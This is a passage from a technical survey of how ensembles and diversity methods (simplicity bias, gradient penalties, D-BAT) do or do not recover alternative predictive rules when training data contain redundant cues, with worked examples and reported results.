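An ensemble of ten can include only about one in 5,900 of the 59,049 smallest sets, but three members are enough to use all 30 features, if the first takes one feature from each group, the second takes another and the third takes the last. At least one of the three then uses four or more of the ten features the designers intended, whichever those are. This falls well short of recovering the intended set, but if a single feature breaks in use, only one member depends on it, and its answer can then differ from those of the other two.

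Breast cancer genes seem to come in groups whose members are roughly interchangeable. *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* presents a 17-gene predictor that compares well with established tests, although it shares at most one gene with each. The paper also uses clustering to identify substitutes for the chosen genes. If each gene had just one perfect substitute, there would be 2^17 = 131,072 equivalent predictors.

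Real substitutes are rarely perfect, and small losses add up. Suppose each of the ten groups has one best feature and two substitutes, and that every substitution raises the error by 0.3 percentage points. If we accept predictors within one percentage point of the best, at most three of the ten features can be substitutes, which leaves 1,161 of the 59,049 sets. The number of acceptable sets therefore depends on the tolerance as much as on the number of features, and a stricter tolerance needs more data to check.

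### Redundancy in images

Images are also redundant, but the evidence for this comes mostly from trained classifiers rather than from the data alone. Researchers often test for redundancy by masking most of an image and checking whether a classifier still gives the same label with high confidence. Studies published around 2021 found that different small subsets of an image's pixels could each be enough for this. This shows that the image contains several separate pieces of evidence that the classifier can use. It doesn't show that each piece would predict the labels of a whole training set, which is what a cue must do. Heavily masked images are also unlike ordinary training data, so the classifier's confidence on them may be misplaced.

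These results also weaken one assumption in the argument about ensembles. If any of several pixel subsets is enough for the same network, the network behaves more like "either" in the two-cue table than like "first cue". A single model can therefore rely on several redundant features at once. When it does, the number of interchangeable features in the images is a poor guide to how many different rules separately trained models will learn.

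*Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* (Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues, 2022) compares the internal activity of networks of the same design when they are given the same images. The networks were trained on standard image sets, including handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Networks with similar accuracy differed internally. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples went with larger internal differences and more variation in the predictions. Some of the measured difference may be trivial, since the measure ignores only linear transformations of the activity and can count other harmless rearrangements as real differences. The images stayed the same while the settings changed, so the amount of variation among the models cannot be determined from the data alone.

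## What an ensemble trained without a diversity rule contains

Most neural network ensembles come from training one design several times on the same data with the same settings. Only the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples change from run to run. Nothing in this procedure rewards members for relying on different cues, so they will do so only if these random differences can lead them to. Whether they can depends mostly on how hard the cues are to learn relative to one another.

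### Members as random draws

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, treat each trained member as a random draw from a distribution over functions. The network design, the data and the settings fix the distribution, and chance in training determines which function is drawn. They trained 100 members for each combination of ten network designs and three sets of small images, 3,000 networks in all. Members trained in the same way often gave quite different probabilities to the correct answer for the same image, but the distribution of those probabilities over all 10,000 test images was nearly the same for each member. Two members can therefore have the same accuracy and overall confidence while disagreeing about particular images, and we can't tell from these summary figures whether they use the same cues.

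If each member independently relies on a cue with probability p, the chance that none of the M members relies on it is (1 − p)^M, the formula given earlier. Research on which cues networks learn provides evidence about p.

### One simplest cue, shared by every member

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural network training to find simple functions rather than complicated ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured it on artificial data whose cues they could rank by simplicity. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, each of which was a cue. A linear cue puts the two classes on either side of zero, so one threshold separates them. A slab cue puts the classes in alternating bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds for five bands and six for seven. Shah and colleagues call a cue simpler if it needs fewer thresholds.

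In one data set, a single linear cue and 49 five-band cues each predicted every label. Shah and colleagues tested which cues the trained networks used by shuffling a cue's values across the inputs, which breaks its link to the label. The networks did no better than guessing when the linear cue was shuffled, but shuffling all the band cues at once had no effect. Even with 249 band cues beside one linear cue, the networks relied on the linear cue alone. They could have learned the band cues, since the same designs reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples when the linear cue was removed.

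The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so either one indicated the class. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues proved that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on a linear cue and a three-band cue, it puts nearly all its weight on the linear cue, while its weight on the three-band cue stays close to its random starting value. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They define a feature rigorously and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

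In one experiment, half of the linear cue's values carried no information, so a classifier using it could be right only 75% of the time, while many seven-band cues remained perfectly predictive. Every network relied on the linear cue and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten members stayed at 75%, the accuracy of a single network.

Different starting weights were very unlikely to have helped. In a related test, Shah and colleagues started training from weights partway between those of a random network and those of a network that already used band cues. When the starting weights were no more than halfway to the second network, training still produced a network that relied only on the linear cue. Changing the random seed changes the starting weights far less than this.

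Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference by treating training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of relying on a rule is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label needed to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose a simple rule costs 100 bits and is right 95% of the time, which makes D about 0.29, while a complicated rule costs 1,000 bits and is always right. The simple rule is cheaper up to about 3,140 examples, and the complicated one is cheaper after that. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that networks moved between features as the amount of data grew, in the order that the theory predicted.

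For perfect cues, D is zero, so training selects the rule with the shortest description. Increasing N with data of the same kind cannot change which cue it selects. Every member minimises the same objective, so two members can differ only if two rules are about equally short.

The theory explains another of Shah and colleagues' experiments less well. In that experiment, a linear cue gave no information on 10% of inputs, so relying on it takes about 4,000 extra bits to encode the labels of 40,000 examples. A seven-band rule takes 56 numbers (a direction in 50 dimensions and six thresholds), or fewer than 1,000 bits at 16 bits each. An ideal compressor would have switched to the band rule, but the networks did not. Marty and colleagues measure description length relative to the learning algorithm, so their account can accommodate this result if band rules have long descriptions for networks.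 That length has to be measured in training, because the length of the rule on paper does not predict it.

### Equally easy cues, divided by chance

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) reach a much more favourable result for ensembles in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, where they try to explain why averaging networks that differ only in their random seeds improves accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, ten networks of the same design averaged 71.66% accuracy individually and reached 76.85% as an ensemble.

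Their explanation starts from data with several "views". A car in a photograph may be recognisable by its wheels, its headlights or its windows, but some photographs hide one of these. Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. In each class, 80% of the examples have both features, 10% have only the first at full strength, and 10% have only the second at full strength.

On these data, the network first learns one of the two features for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training examples correctly. Those examples then have almost no further effect on the weights. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other feature, so it memorises them from incidental noise in each example. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training examples and 90% on new ones.

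The starting weights determine which of a class's two features a network learns, and each is equally likely. An ensemble of M members therefore includes both features of a class with probability 1 − 2^(1−M), which is 94% for five members and 99.8% for ten. The chance that at least one class is missing a feature grows with the number of classes. If the choices for 100 classes were independent, ten members would include both features of every class about 82% of the time.

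Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks with many classes. If a fraction μ of the examples show only one feature clearly, a single network misclassifies about μ/2 of new examples, and a small ensemble misclassifies at most μ/1000. The number of members needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of classes.

They also looked for the effect in practice. Heat maps showed that ten trained networks used different parts of the same car photographs. In another test, they gave networks only an eighth of the channels of an intermediate layer. A single network's accuracy fell from 76.09% to 70.84%, while the ensemble's fell only from 80.33% to 78.75%. On artificial data without several views, such as inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, ensembles brought no consistent improvement.

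Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem assumes features they call "symmetric", so neither is inherently harder to learn. Even if one is consistently stronger in the data, the starting weights can reverse the order in which the network learns them. In their experiments, Shah and colleagues instead made one cue simpler than all the others, and no random seed reversed the learning order.

Shah and colleagues also tested equally simple cues, each with five bands, and found that different ensemble members relied on different cues. The training set was small, so each network was only about 75% accurate, but an ensemble of five improved on this by roughly 15 percentage points and an ensemble of ten by roughly 20.

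An ordinary ensemble will therefore probably collect several cues of similar difficulty, such as wheels and headlights. When one cue is simple and another complicated, which is the case designers usually worry about, it is much less likely to include both. Scimeca and colleagues' networks favoured colour over the other features whatever their design, and Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features tend to be simple. They also suggest that ensembles improve accuracy in practice by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complicated ones such as shape.

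### How many members random drawing takes

Even when all k cues are equally difficult, an ensemble can be too small. If each member's answer can depend on at most s of the cues, the ensemble needs at least k/s members to flag every mixed input.

Suppose that M members each respond to at most s cues and that M × s is less than k. Then at least one cue affects no member. Some mixed input has that cue as no and every other cue as yes. On this input, the cues each member responds to are all yes, as they are in the training examples labelled yes. Every member fits those examples, so every member answers yes and the ensemble does not flag this input. Flagging every mixed input therefore requires M × s to be at least k.

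With ten cues and members that use one cue each, the bound k/s is ten. Ten members are enough if each uses a different cue, because every mixed input has at least one cue at yes and one at no. With five cues per member the bound is two, but two members are not enough. They would have to divide the cues between them, and they would then agree on any mixed input where the first member's cues have mixed values and the second member's cues all match the first member's answer. Four members are enough if each half of the cues has one member that answers yes only when all of its cues are yes and another that answers yes when any of them is. The bound doesn't constrain members that use all the cues, since k/s is then one.

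Members trained at random do not divide the cues so neatly. If each member picks one of ten cues with equal probability, the first member always adds a new cue. The second does so with probability 9/10, the next new cue after that arrives with probability 8/10 per member, and so on. The average number of members needed to see all ten cues is the sum of the average waiting times:

10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29.3

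An ensemble of ten members includes all ten cues less than once in 2,700 attempts, and includes 6.5 of them on average. It needs 51 members to have a 95% chance of including all ten.

This gets much worse when training favors some cues over others. If training picks a cue 1% of the time, it takes the 299 members calculated earlier to have a 95% chance of including that cue, and ten members have only a 9.6% chance. If training picks one cue 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time, it takes about 283 members on average to see all ten.

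An ensemble that lacks some cues can still flag many inputs. If a fraction q of all possible members would dissent on an input, M members all give the same answer with probability (1 − q)^M + q^M. For example, if there are ten equally likely cues and one has the opposite value to the other nine, q is 10% and five members are unanimous 59% of the time. The table gives the chance that such an ensemble misses a conflict.

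| Cues that conflict with the rest, out of ten | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 59% | 35% |
| 2 | 68% | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 58% | 17% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

Small ensembles therefore detect conflicts that split the cues evenly, but often miss the failure of a single cue. These figures also assume that training is equally likely to pick any of the cues. When every network relies on the same cue, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, the chance of missing a conflict is close to 100% for an ensemble of any size.

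Unanimity among many members is also weak evidence that only one cue is available. If 100 independently trained members all rely on the same cue, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often training picks another cue is still about 3%.

### Rewarding disagreement on the training data

An obvious response is to reward members for differing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers, mostly with four members each. They trained the members together and tried four terms, at various strengths, that rewarded or penalised differences between the members' predictions on the training images.

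For small networks, rewarding diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles. For large networks of the kind people normally use, it reduced accuracy in 61% of 134 ensembles and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the accuracy of an ensemble of three fell from 71.49% to 70.16% under the strongest reward. When diversity was penalised instead, 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks did as well as ordinary ones or better.

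Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often members are already right. Large networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence. If all members give nearly full probability to the correct answer, they can disagree more only if at least one of them gives that answer less probability. The reward does not target the images the ensemble would get wrong, and most of the images on which it increased disagreement were ones an ordinary ensemble classified correctly.

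Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied a related method, which trains all members together to minimise the error of their average, the output the user will rely on. This also rewards diversity, because the error of the average equals the members' average error minus a measure of their diversity. On ImageNet, joint training did worse than independent training for all eight network designs. Five members of one design reached 62.74% accuracy with joint training and 68.10% with independent training. For another design the figures were 42.69% and 56.25%.

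Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to what they call learner collusion, in which members raise their measured diversity without learning anything different. Suppose the correct value is 10 and two members both predict 10. If one shifts to 5 and the other to 15, the average is still 10, but the measured diversity (the average squared distance from the mean) rises from 0 to 25. In four prediction tasks on tabular data, they removed each member's constant shift, which typically eliminated about half of the diversity that joint training had produced. Leaving out some members at random also raised the error sharply, as one would expect if members' errors cancelled each other. The cancellation worked less well on new data than on the training data.

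The example of k cues suggests why such rules are unlikely to recover missing hypotheses. All consistent hypotheses give the same answer on every training input, so a reward for disagreement on those inputs cannot favour a member that uses a second cue over another copy of the first. Members can earn the reward only by becoming less confident or getting labels wrong. Training members to disagree on unlabelled inputs, where the cues can conflict, avoids this problem, and neither study's negative results rule out this approach. Abe and colleagues found that earlier work reported significant gains only with small networks or additional training data.

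They also tried a milder way of obtaining diversity, combining different designs of similar accuracy. This helped slightly, but choosing more accurate members helped much more, even though the most accurate networks made very similar predictions. Choosing accurate members is good advice for accuracy on ordinary test images, but it gives no assurance about mixed inputs, where accurate members may agree only because they share a cue.

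### Averaging members instead of listing them

Most of these studies evaluate an ensemble by its average prediction, which can be right even when no member is. Recovery instead requires keeping the members separate so that someone can choose among them.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, cows always stand on grass and camels always have brown fur. Two models both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. They then receive a photograph of a brown dog on grass:

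| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model that uses the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the two models correctly predicts "dog", even though each model alone is wrong. The two spurious features support different wrong answers, so averaging halves the weight of each. The support for "dog" is the same in both models, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

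Lin and colleagues studied a method that averages the weights of a general image model with those of a copy further trained on ImageNet. On five altered versions of ImageNet, the averaged model correctly classified a substantial number of images that both original models got wrong. Their theory explains this by assuming there are many spurious features, each of which stops matching the label with some probability in new conditions. A model that uses more of these features depends less on each one, so averaging over several can improve accuracy without removing any. This contradicts the usual advice to learn only the features that stay reliable.

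The effect requires the members to be similarly confident. If the model that uses the fur had scores three times as large, the average would favour "camel". Lin and colleagues found this problem in practice because the further-trained model was overconfident on unfamiliar images. Training it with techniques that limit overconfidence raised average accuracy on the five altered sets by about 1.9 percentage points.

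It also requires at least three possible answers. With yes/no labels, if two members each give the wrong answer more than half the probability, so does their average. Averaging can still help in another way if the members use different cues that fail separately. Suppose nine members each use a different cue, and each cue independently gives the wrong answer on 20% of new inputs. Each member is right 80% of the time, but the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all nine use the same cue, the majority is right 80% of the time.

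This benefit disappears when the cues fail together. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles which depend on spurious features may still fail in the worst case. One change can break several cues at once, as when moving the coin in CoinRun separated it from both the wall and the rightward direction. If ten members each use a different cue, and a change in conditions reverses every cue except the one the designers intended, the average puts nine tenths of its weight on the wrong answer. The right member is still among the ten, and a few correctly labelled examples from the new conditions are enough to identify it.

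## Finding the next model by forbidding the input features already used

Models that rely on different perfect cues give the same answers on the training inputs, so rewarding different answers there cannot separate them. But they differ in how their answers would change if one cue changed alone, which we can calculate at the training inputs. A sequential search can use this calculation to train members one at a time, making each new one rely on inputs that the earlier ones ignored.

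### Input gradients

An input gradient lists how fast a model's output changes as each input feature changes slightly while the others stay fixed. Suppose a model answers yes when the score 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ is positive. Its input gradient is (3, 0.1), which shows that it relies mostly on x₁. This gradient is the same everywhere, but in a neural network it varies with the input. Calculating it takes about as much work as making a prediction, so a training procedure can do it at every step.

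In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used input gradients to control what a network relies on. A confident network can look insensitive to every input when the gradient is taken of its probabilities. If p is the probability of yes, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the underlying score, or about 1% of it at p = 0.99. They therefore used the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities over the classes. With two classes, this gradient is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the score, so at p = 0.99 it keeps 98% of the size.

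Input gradients can also highlight the wrong inputs. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested them on images in which the informative block is at the top in some cases but not in others. It reports that the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the top block even in images where it carried no information, because that block was informative in other images. A procedure that uses gradients to identify which inputs a model relies on may therefore forbid inputs that the model does not use on that example.

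### Train, mark, penalise, repeat

Ross and colleagues called their search "find-another-explanation". It has five steps:

1. Train a model in the usual way.
2. Calculate its input gradient for every training example, and mark the inputs where the gradient is at least a fraction c of its largest value. They often used c = 0.67, which marked 2–5% of the entries.
3. Train another model on the same data, with a penalty for sensitivity to the marked inputs.
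4. Add the inputs that this model relies on to the marks, and return to step 3.
5. Stop when accuracy falls, or when the gradients no longer change from round to round.

The quantity that training minimises is

loss = −Σ log p(correct label) + λ₁ Σ (A(n, d) × G(n, d))² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first sum, over the training examples, is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In the second, A(n, d) is 1 if input d is marked for example n and 0 otherwise, and G(n, d) is the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to that input. The last sum keeps the network's weights θ small. When A is zero everywhere, this is ordinary training.

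Developers usually choose settings like the strength λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same misleading cues. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ outweighs the first term and reduces accuracy to about chance.

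### How many rules the search found

In the clearest test, Ross and colleagues built small coloured grids in two classes that exactly two rules could separate. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training found the corner rule from every random start. The search found the corner rule in the first round and the top-row rule in the second. In the third round, accuracy was no better than guessing and the gradients were noise, so the search returned only those two rules.

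That third round needed a penalty 1,000 times stronger than the second. Ross and colleagues warn that the accuracy figure may be misleading, since a penalty that strong could spoil training by itself. They give more weight to the gradients having stopped changing.

The other data sets gave less tidy results:

- **Iris-Cancer** joins four flower measurements to 30 tumour measurements, and either group can separate the classes. The first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models relied on them less, and did better on test data without them.
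- **Decoy MNIST** consists of handwritten digits with a grey patch whose shade gives away the digit in training but is random in testing. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, against 96% for the same network on digits without patches. One further round was enough to recover that baseline, but by the last round the models had partly gone back to the patch.
- **20 Newsgroups** consists of messages from an atheist and a Christian discussion group. The words with most influence changed from round to round, and accuracy on the training messages mostly stayed high, but there was no clear point at which one rule ended and another began.

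Iris-Cancer also shows a weakness in the stopping rule. The later models were less accurate than the first on the training data but more accurate in the new conditions, so stopping at the first drop in training accuracy would have discarded the more useful models. The rule works best when all the cues are equally easy to learn. When the intended cue is harder to learn than the others, the rule needs to tolerate some drop in training accuracy.

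Researchers have since applied the same loop to other parts of a network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) collects the main directions in a trained network's weights, then trains again without updating the weights along those directions. This uncovered more varied features in a case of extreme simplicity bias. According to the paper, the general problem still has no generic solution.

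### Training the members together

Sequential search depends on the order in which the models appear. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, trained all the members at once and penalised each pair for having similar gradients:

loss = Σ (prediction loss of each member) + λ Σ (average of cos² between the gradients of each pair)

The cosine measures the angle between two gradients. Its square is 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are perpendicular. The reason for using it comes from a small calculation. If we move an input x by a small step ε in the direction that raises member g's output fastest, member f's output changes by about

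ε × (gradient of f) · (gradient of g)

The penalty is zero when the two members' gradients are perpendicular, so the change that affects one member most has no effect on the other. Unlike a reward for different answers, the penalty does not require any member to get a training example wrong.

If the input has D dimensions, at most D gradients can be mutually perpendicular at any point, so an ensemble can have at most D fully independent members. The designers must also choose the number of members in advance. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018), an earlier version of the method, assumed that this number was known. In the 2019 experiments, Ross and colleagues tried sizes from 2 to 13 and kept the one that did best on held-out data.

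In tests on five standard data sets, models were trained on the half of the examples closest to the average and scored on the rest by area under the curve. The method raised the score of ordinary ensembles from 0.87 to 0.96 on radar measurements of the upper atmosphere and from 0.92 to 0.96 on a mushroom data set. On the other three data sets, the gain was at most 0.01. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the method made no difference with over a million patient visits (0.750 either way), but with 1,000 training examples it raised the score from 0.684 to 0.711.

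In the intensive-care models, the penalty also divided overlapping inputs between ensemble members. High creatinine and high blood urea nitrogen are both signs of kidney failure, but ordinary networks associated high creatinine with a slightly lower risk of death, which confused clinicians. When two members were trained together, one associated high creatinine with death, as expected, and the other main inputs were roughly split between the two.

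### Gradients that point away from real data

Two models with perpendicular gradients can still make the same predictions on real data. Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is zero in all real data. One model uses the score x₁ + x₂ and another uses x₁ − x₂. Their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, so the penalty is zero. But both scores equal x₁ on every real input, so the models make identical predictions.

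Images have many such directions. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and this part is called the data manifold. Two networks can satisfy the penalty by responding differently to pixel patterns that never occur in photographs. A similar loophole exists for directions in a network's internal representation.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, closed the loophole for inputs with a second penalty. They first learn the shape of the manifold from unlabelled images, then project each gradient onto it and penalise the squared length of whatever the projection removes:

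‖ projection of the gradient − gradient ‖²

In the example above, this pushes both models towards the gradient (1, 0), where the first penalty is at its maximum, so the pair no longer counts as diverse. The limit on the number of independent members also changes from D to the dimension of the manifold.

The unlabelled images must come from conditions in which the cues vary separately. If k cues always match and are coded as +1 and −1, all the training inputs lie on one line, from all −1 to all +1. A manifold learned from them has one dimension and allows only one independent member. A single-cue model with gradient (1, 0, …, 0) would incur a penalty of 1 − 1/k, or 0.9 with ten cues, while a model that weighs all cues equally would incur none. The penalty would therefore push members towards the same rule. Teney and colleagues avoided this by using unlabelled test images, which contain the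 missing combinations of cues.

### Four pictures in one

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages. Each image has four tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1, a 0 or 1 from a photographed house number, a pullover or a coat, and a car or a truck. In training, all four tiles match the label, so this is the cue example with k = 4. In each of the four test sets, a different tile matches the label and the other three are random. A model that relies on one tile does well on that tile's test set and scores about 50% on the others.

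An ordinary network used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set, so these figures are achievable only if someone can pick the best model for each test set.

| Training method | Models | Handwritten digit | House number | Car or truck | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 99.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
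| Squared-cosine penalty | 8 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 63.0 |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 1,024 | 99.5 | 58.1 | 63.0 | 71.9 |
| Both penalties | 8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning | 8 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 67.4 | 84.8 |
| Training on the test conditions, with labels | – | 99.9 | 92.4 | 68.6 | 85.5 |

Without the manifold requirement, each model relied on one or a few pixels. Each tile covers 64 pixels, and many pixels of the digit predict the label on their own, so models can have perpendicular gradients and still all rely on the digit. An earlier method from 2021, which penalised the dot product of the gradients instead of the squared cosine, had the same problem. It averaged 79.2% with 128 models but only 64.2% with eight.

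During fine-tuning, each model trains further without the penalties, on images that keep only the pixels it responds to more strongly than the other models do. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to the penalties.

As few as four models did well on all four test sets, and results stayed good up to 24. Beyond that they got worse, which fits an estimated manifold dimension of about 24. One tile can supply several independent patterns, so the number of members that differ meaningfully can exceed the number of tiles. Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of models whose training converges could measure how many solutions a data set allows, an idea that resembles the 2017 stopping rule. They left a proper test to later work. The car-or-truck tile shows why the threshold matters. It matches every training label, but even a model trained directly on it gets only 68.6% of new images right.

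The method also helped to recognise tumours in microscope images of tissue from hospitals absent from the training data. The usual classifier had an accuracy of 68.4%, and the best result from a set of 12 models was 82.5%. With nine other pretrained networks as the starting point, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 percentage points. The best model for one group of new hospitals was typically not the best for another, so picking one still requires labelled images from the hospitals where it will be used. A small number may be enough, because accuracy on 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000) almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the rest.

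### Ten rounds for ten cues

In the example of k cues, suppose that each training run in the sequential search produces a model that relies on one cue, the easiest one without a mark. The search then marks that cue, so the first k rounds return k models, each relying on a different cue. In round k + 1 every cue has a mark, so the model can only guess, its accuracy falls to 50% if the labels are balanced, and the search stops.

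After k successful rounds, the search has found k models. It needs ten rounds to cover ten cues, although 2^1022 functions fit the data. Random training needed about 29 members on average to cover them when the cues were equally likely, and about 283 when it strongly favoured one. The sequential search needs ten in both cases, because it marks each cue after its first appearance and excludes it from later rounds.

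These k models flag every mixed input, but they recover the designers' intended rule only if it depends on a single cue. With two cues, the search returns "first cue" and "second cue" but never "both" or "either", because each of those rules uses the cue forbidden after the first round. More generally, the search cannot return two combinations that share a cue. If the designers of a ten-cue system meant "yes only if all ten cues are yes", each single-cue model agrees with them on 511 of the 1,022 mixed patterns, which is chance level.

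Training the members together also fails to recover the combinations. With cues coded as +1 and −1, "both" corresponds to the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 and "either" to x₁ + x₂ + 1. The two rules disagree on every mixed input, but they have the same gradient, (1, 1). The squared cosine between their gradients is 1, so the penalty is the same as for two identical models.

The joint penalty does not even single out the individual cues. With three cues, consider members with these scores:

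- 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃
- 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃
- −x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃

All three models fit the training data, and their gradients are mutually perpendicular, so they incur no penalty. But on every mixed input, the first, second, and third models give the opposite of the third, second, and first cues, respectively. Together they flag every mixed input, though the ensemble contains none of the three cues. Marking inputs rules this out because a new model must then have no sensitivity to a used cue, whereas perpendicular gradients allow positive and negative overlaps to cancel.

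### When the first model already uses every cue

The k-round result assumes that each model relies on a single cue. Strong simplicity bias can make this roughly true, as it did for the collages, but when cues match perfectly and are equally difficult, a model can instead rely on all of them. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero. Within each training example, all the cues have the same value, so each training step changes their weights by the same amount, and the model ends up relying on them equally. A penalty on squared weights also encourages this. Spreading a total weight W evenly over ten cues gives a penalty of W²/10, compared with W² for putting it all on one cue.

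The gradient of such a model is equally large for all ten cues, so the search forbids them all after the first round. The second model can then do no better than chance, and the search stops with a single member. Ross and colleagues suggested the size of the final collection as a rough measure of redundancy in the data. Here that size would be one, the value for data with no redundancy, even though any of the ten cues would have been enough on its own.

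Models that use some of the cues fall between these cases. Suppose there are ten cues, and each model answers yes only when all the cues in its own group are yes:

| Cues per model | Models found | Mixed patterns flagged, out of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,022 |
| 2 | 5 | 780 |
| 5 | 2 | 62 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

The number of flagged patterns depends on how the models combine their cues as well as on the group size. If the two five-cue models took majority votes instead, they would flag 512 patterns. In each case the search uses all the cues and then stops, as its stopping rule requires. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that no unmarked cue is left, but not that the members disagree wherever the cues do.

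## Training members to disagree on unlabelled data

Marking inputs and separating gradients both control what a model relies on, but two members can satisfy either rule and still give the same answer on many mixed inputs. Another family of methods compares the members' answers directly. This needs no labels, because we can tell whether two answers differ without knowing the correct one. It does need a second data set, the *unlabelled target data*, made up of inputs from the conditions in which people will use the model. In CoinRun, these could be images from levels with displaced coins, without the rewards.

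### The shared objective

Benoit and colleagues write the objective of these methods in one form:

loss = Σ (prediction loss of each member on the labelled data) + α × (average agreement between pairs of members on the unlabelled data)

The first part of the loss keeps every member consistent with the training data, and the second pushes the members to disagree on new inputs, with α setting the balance between the two. The methods differ mainly in how they measure agreement, and therefore in how much disagreement minimizes the loss.

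*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains why unlabelled data make the search manageable. Too many functions fit the training data to search them all, but functions that give the same answer on every unlabelled input can be treated as one. Suppose there are ten cues, hypotheses depend only on the cues, and the unlabelled data contain only three of the 1,022 mixed patterns. Then there are 2^3 = 8 distinguishable hypotheses instead of 2^1022. However, the search cannot separate hypotheses that differ only on the missing patterns.

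If the unlabelled data contain no mixed inputs, members can disagree only by contradicting the training labels, as happens when developers reward disagreement on the training data.

### D-BAT: the greatest possible disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree: Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability*, introduced D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). It trains the first member in the usual way and then holds it fixed while training a second, with this penalty on each unlabelled input:

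−log [p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two members' probabilities of "yes". The expression in brackets is the chance that they give different answers if each draws its answer independently from its own probabilities. If the first member gives "yes" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71 when the second also gives it 90%, 0.69 when the second gives it 50%, and 0.20 when the second gives it 10%. With more than two classes, the method treats one member's predicted class as "yes" and all the others together as "no".

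This loss is designed for the worst case. The designers do not know which consistent hypothesis is right, so the first member's error in new conditions could be as large as its disagreement with the most different consistent hypothesis. D-BAT is meant to find that hypothesis and add it to the ensemble. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both members at once, but found this unstable.

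They prove that the method works on the two-cue example. Suppose the first member has learned "first cue" and the unlabelled data contain both mixed patterns equally often. The second member can then disagree with the first on every mixed input only by learning "second cue". The proof holds only if both mixed patterns are present.

Pagliardini and colleagues trained two members and kept the one with the higher validation accuracy. The first three data sets below have two cues that match the label perfectly in training, and the last three are more natural. The unlabelled data came from the same conditions as the test data.

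| Data set | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, each with its own colour | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit joined to an item of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Birds on land or water (Waterbirds) | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| 65 kinds of object in a new style (Office-Home) | 50.4% | 51.1% |

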